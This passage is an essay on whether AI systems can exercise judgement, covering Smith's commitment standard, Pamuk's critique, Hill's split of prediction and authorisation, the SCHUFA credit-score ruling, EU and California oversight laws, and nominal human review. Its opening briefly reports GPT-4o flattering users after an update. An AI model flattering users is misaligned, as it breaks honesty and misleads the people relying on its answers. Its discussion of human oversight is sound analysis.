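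Caring about the truth is harder to test. We usually recognise it in people when they put the truth ahead of their own interests, as when a scientist withdraws her best-known paper after finding an error in it. The closest equivalent for a chatbot is giving users an unwelcome answer. GPT-4o failed that test after an update made it flatter its users, so behaviour can show that a commitment to the truth is missing.

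Success would be weaker evidence that the commitment is there, because developers can reward a model for disagreeing with users. Still, we don't conclude that adults' honesty is fake just because their parents praised them for telling the truth. A more informative test would be whether the behaviour continues in situations unlike any in the model's training, with no sign that anyone is checking.

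What a system has at stake depends on its circumstances as well as its behaviour. A surgeon who makes a bad mistake may lose her licence and have to live with what she did. Training penalises a model, but as Turing recognised, a penalty can make behaviour less likely without the machine feeling anything. Nobody has shown that giving a wrong answer is bad for the model.

By "commitment", Smith may therefore mean a pattern of checking, correcting and holding firm under pressure. Current systems show some of this, unevenly, and may come to show more. If commitment is instead something that no behaviour could reveal, no experiment could refute Smith's claim, but a hospital couldn't use it to predict whether a machine or a doctor would make more mistakes.

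### A standard that people also miss

The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk objected in 2023 that Smith's standard is highly idealised. Smith admitted that people often fail to meet it, but he took some comfort from complaints about the state of public debate, which he saw as a sign that people haven't forgotten what good judgement is. Pamuk found this hardly reassuring. If people regularly fall short, we need to know not only that they have the capacity for judgement, but also how often they use it well and what happens when they don't.

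She also noted that ideas of intelligence have changed as machines have improved. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, people regarded feats of mental arithmetic as signs of genius. Once machines could calculate, people commonly dismissed calculation as mindless. A definition of judgement that emphasises whatever machines still lack could likewise change as machines improve.

Pamuk's main objection is to Smith's view of when we should use AI. Smith wrote that until AI is genuinely intelligent, we should use it only if we are prepared to take responsibility for every category, inference and piece of data it relies on. Taken literally, that would rule out almost any large neural network, because nobody can inspect all its steps. Pamuk would instead compare how often, and how badly, people and machines go wrong in a given type of decision. If most judges do worse when they overrule an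 algorithm, as the research on bail found, their capacity for commitment doesn't protect the public or the defendant.

Smith's book also gives no test for which tasks need judgement. Utilitarians, who think the right action is the one with the best consequences, wouldn't accept the division between reckoning and judgement, since in their view finding that action takes only data and calculation. Pamuk tentatively suggests that political decisions need judgement, while reckoning is enough for purely technical ones. This works for easy cases, such as writing a sentencing law or planning a parcel route. It is harder to apply to a bank's cutoff for refusing payments, which looks technical at first but less so once we consider which customers it affects.

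Pamuk's objections show that Smith's standard can't settle where to use machines, but not that it is worthless, because people who fail to meet a standard can still deserve criticism for it. We can blame a judge for not reading the file, but if a machine ignores part of the file, we look to blame the people who built the machine or chose to rely on it.

### Evaluation and the right to conclude

Companies now sell software that does more than predict. In September 2026 a company called TypeSafe AI introduced Jev, a model that gives other software quick classifications, scores and checks, with probabilities attached, instead of written answers. Hill (2026), in *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, asks what happens to an organisation if such evaluations become very cheap. He separates four functions, which the table applies to a loan:

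| Function | General question | Question about a loan |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | What is likely to be true or to happen? | How likely is the applicant to repay? |
| Evaluation | How well does this case meet a criterion? | Does the application satisfy the bank's lending rules? |
| Organisational judgement | Which grounds matter, and what follows from them? | Should a missed payment during an illness count against her? |
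| Authorisation | Are the grounds good enough to commit the organisation? | Should the bank sign the contract? |

The effort each of these functions takes can fall at a different rate. A machine can confirm that an application meets all twenty of a bank's criteria without establishing that they are the right criteria. If a summary of the application leaves out the applicant's illness, even a perfect evaluation of the summary can't take it into account.

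Adding more evaluators may not help much. If nine evaluators were each right 80% of the time, their majority verdict would be right 98% of the time if their mistakes were independent, but only 80% of the time if they always made the same mistakes. Hill cites a study in which nine leading language models provided about as much information as two independent votes. That number applies only to the models and tasks in the study, but the result shows why a long list of approvals may add little to the first one or two.

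Cheaper evaluation could also give people more work. TypeSafe named Jev after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed that using a resource more efficiently can increase total consumption of it. Suppose a firm's staff check 1,000 of its 10,000 monthly payments. If software checks all 10,000 and refers 15% to staff, they review 1,500, but if it refers 2%, they review only 200. Hill presents the increase in evaluation as a hypothesis, offers no new data and doesn't rely on TypeSafe's figures for speed and cost.

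His distinction helps explain why some writers expect AI to make judgement more valuable and others expect it to make judgement abundant. The first group may use "judgement" to mean deciding which grounds matter, while the second may use it to mean scoring and ranking. But the distinction doesn't show that only people can decide which grounds matter, and Hill explicitly avoids assuming that human judgement is better.

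Authorisation differs from the other functions because it depends on a right that the organisation grants. The organisation can grant it in advance, through a policy that lets software act when its confidence is above a set level and sends other cases to a person. Whoever sets that level determines which cases a person sees. The people formally in charge may then have less control than the organisation chart shows.

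### When a score becomes a decision

In a German credit dispute, a court had to decide where prediction ends and decision begins. SCHUFA, a private company, estimates how likely people are to repay loans by assuming they will behave like others with similar characteristics. A woman identified in court as OQ couldn't get a loan after SCHUFA gave a lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held and to delete some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but cited trade secrecy in refusing to reveal which factors it had used or how it had weighted them. It also said it only supplied information and its clients made the decisions.

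SCHUFA's defence resembles the economists' distinction between prediction and judgement. The defence mattered because Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies only to decisions. The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

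The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected the defence in *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023). The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a consumer loan when the score was too low. The Court of Justice held that when a lender draws strongly on a score in this way, producing the score is itself an automated decision. Otherwise, it reasoned, nobody would have to explain the result properly, because SCHUFA could say that it hadn't decided anything and the bank couldn't explain a calculation it had never seen.

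Under this ruling, the difference between a prediction and a decision depends on how people use the output. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that it was uncertain whether the score counted as a decision, and that the Court settled this by relying on the German court's account of how lenders behave. The same score could remain a prediction if a bank used it as one consideration among several. The Court did not specify how much reliance makes a score a decision.

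The ruling also shows how people can still judge payoffs when nobody judges individual cases. Suppose a bank refuses everyone whose predicted chance of repayment is below 90%. Its managers judged the payoffs when they chose that cutoff, but they did so once, for all applicants. When someone with a predicted chance of 89% applies, nobody considers whether she in particular deserves a loan.

The Court didn't ban credit scoring outright. According to its press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), the German court still had to decide whether German law contained a valid exception. In a 2025 case about an Austrian credit agency, the Court of Justice added that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles behind such a decision. A company that claims trade secrecy must let a court or regulator weigh that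 claim against the person's right to know.

### Laws that require a person

Article 22 of the GDPR allows fully automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises them and protects the person's interests. A company that relies on a contract or consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give her side and contest the decision.

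Article 14 of the EU's AI Act goes further for high-risk systems, which include many used in credit, employment and the courts. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

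The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments in July 2026 postponed these duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

A narrower California law covers discipline and dismissal at work. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to the National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely primarily on one, a person must corroborate the decision, and the employer can't use any output that person finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

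The employer must also tell the employee that it relied primarily on the system and that a person corroborated the output, as the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* explains. Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025 that would also have covered hiring and promotion.

California avoids the question that the SCHUFA case raised. An analysis of the bill for the California State Assembly lists predictions, scores, recommendations and decisions as forms of output, so an employer gains nothing by calling a score a mere prediction. But the law doesn't define "primarily relies", so an employer could understate how much weight it gave the software.

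The requirement to corroborate may also be weaker than it sounds, because the reviewer may use either the data behind the output or other evidence, such as personnel files and interviews. Suppose software recommends dismissing a saleswoman because her sales have fallen. A reviewer who looks only at the sales records will confirm the fall, but would have to speak to her supervisor to learn that she had spent three months training new staff.

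### Who answers for the verdict

One argument for these laws is that only a person can answer for a verdict. A machine can't pay compensation, lose a licence or go to prison. It can produce reasons, but they may not describe what caused its output.

In law, however, the party held responsible for a decision doesn't have to be the one who made it, or even a human being. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia heard the case of a passenger misinformed about bereavement fares by Air Canada's chatbot. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate him. No employee had approved the chatbot's answer, but the company was still liable for it. If the chatbot had been liable instead, the passenger could not have collected compensation from it, because it owned nothing.

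So accountability doesn't by itself require a person to make or approve each verdict. A person is more useful when the affected individual needs somebody who can listen to an objection and change the result, provided that person actually reviews the case.

Some reviewers barely look at the decisions they sign. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported on a system at the US health insurer Cigna that flagged claims for rejection and passed them to the company's doctors to sign. Over two months, the doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed ProPublica's description of the process. Nobody can read a patient's records in 1.2 seconds, so if the figure is right, the doctors' approval was only nominal.

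A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, though. If a machine makes 1,000 recommendations and 20 are wrong, a perfect reviewer would reverse those 20 and approve the other 980. A reviewer who reversed 20 at random would have the same 98% approval rate, but on average would catch fewer than one of the mistakes and reverse more than 19 correct recommendations.

An employer can tell the two reviewers apart by adding recommendations it knows are wrong. If it added 50, the perfect reviewer would reverse all of them, while the random one, still reversing 2%, would reverse about one. Airports use a similar check when they insert images of weapons into the X-rays that security staff examine.

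Nominal review can also put the blame on the wrong person. Hill cites the anthropologist Madeleine Elish's work on how human operators can be blamed for failures in complex automated systems they had little control over. Part of this problem arose after one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors decided Uber wasn't criminally liable. The safety driver, who investigators said had been looking at her phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was at fault, but investigators also criticised Uber for doing too little to check that its drivers were paying attention.

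Reviewers can reasonably answer for a verdict if they have the evidence, enough time to consider it, and the power to reverse the machine's decision without being punished for slowing things down. If an organisation doesn't give them these, most of the responsibility belongs to the managers who chose the system, set its thresholds and decided how many cases each reviewer had to approve in a day.
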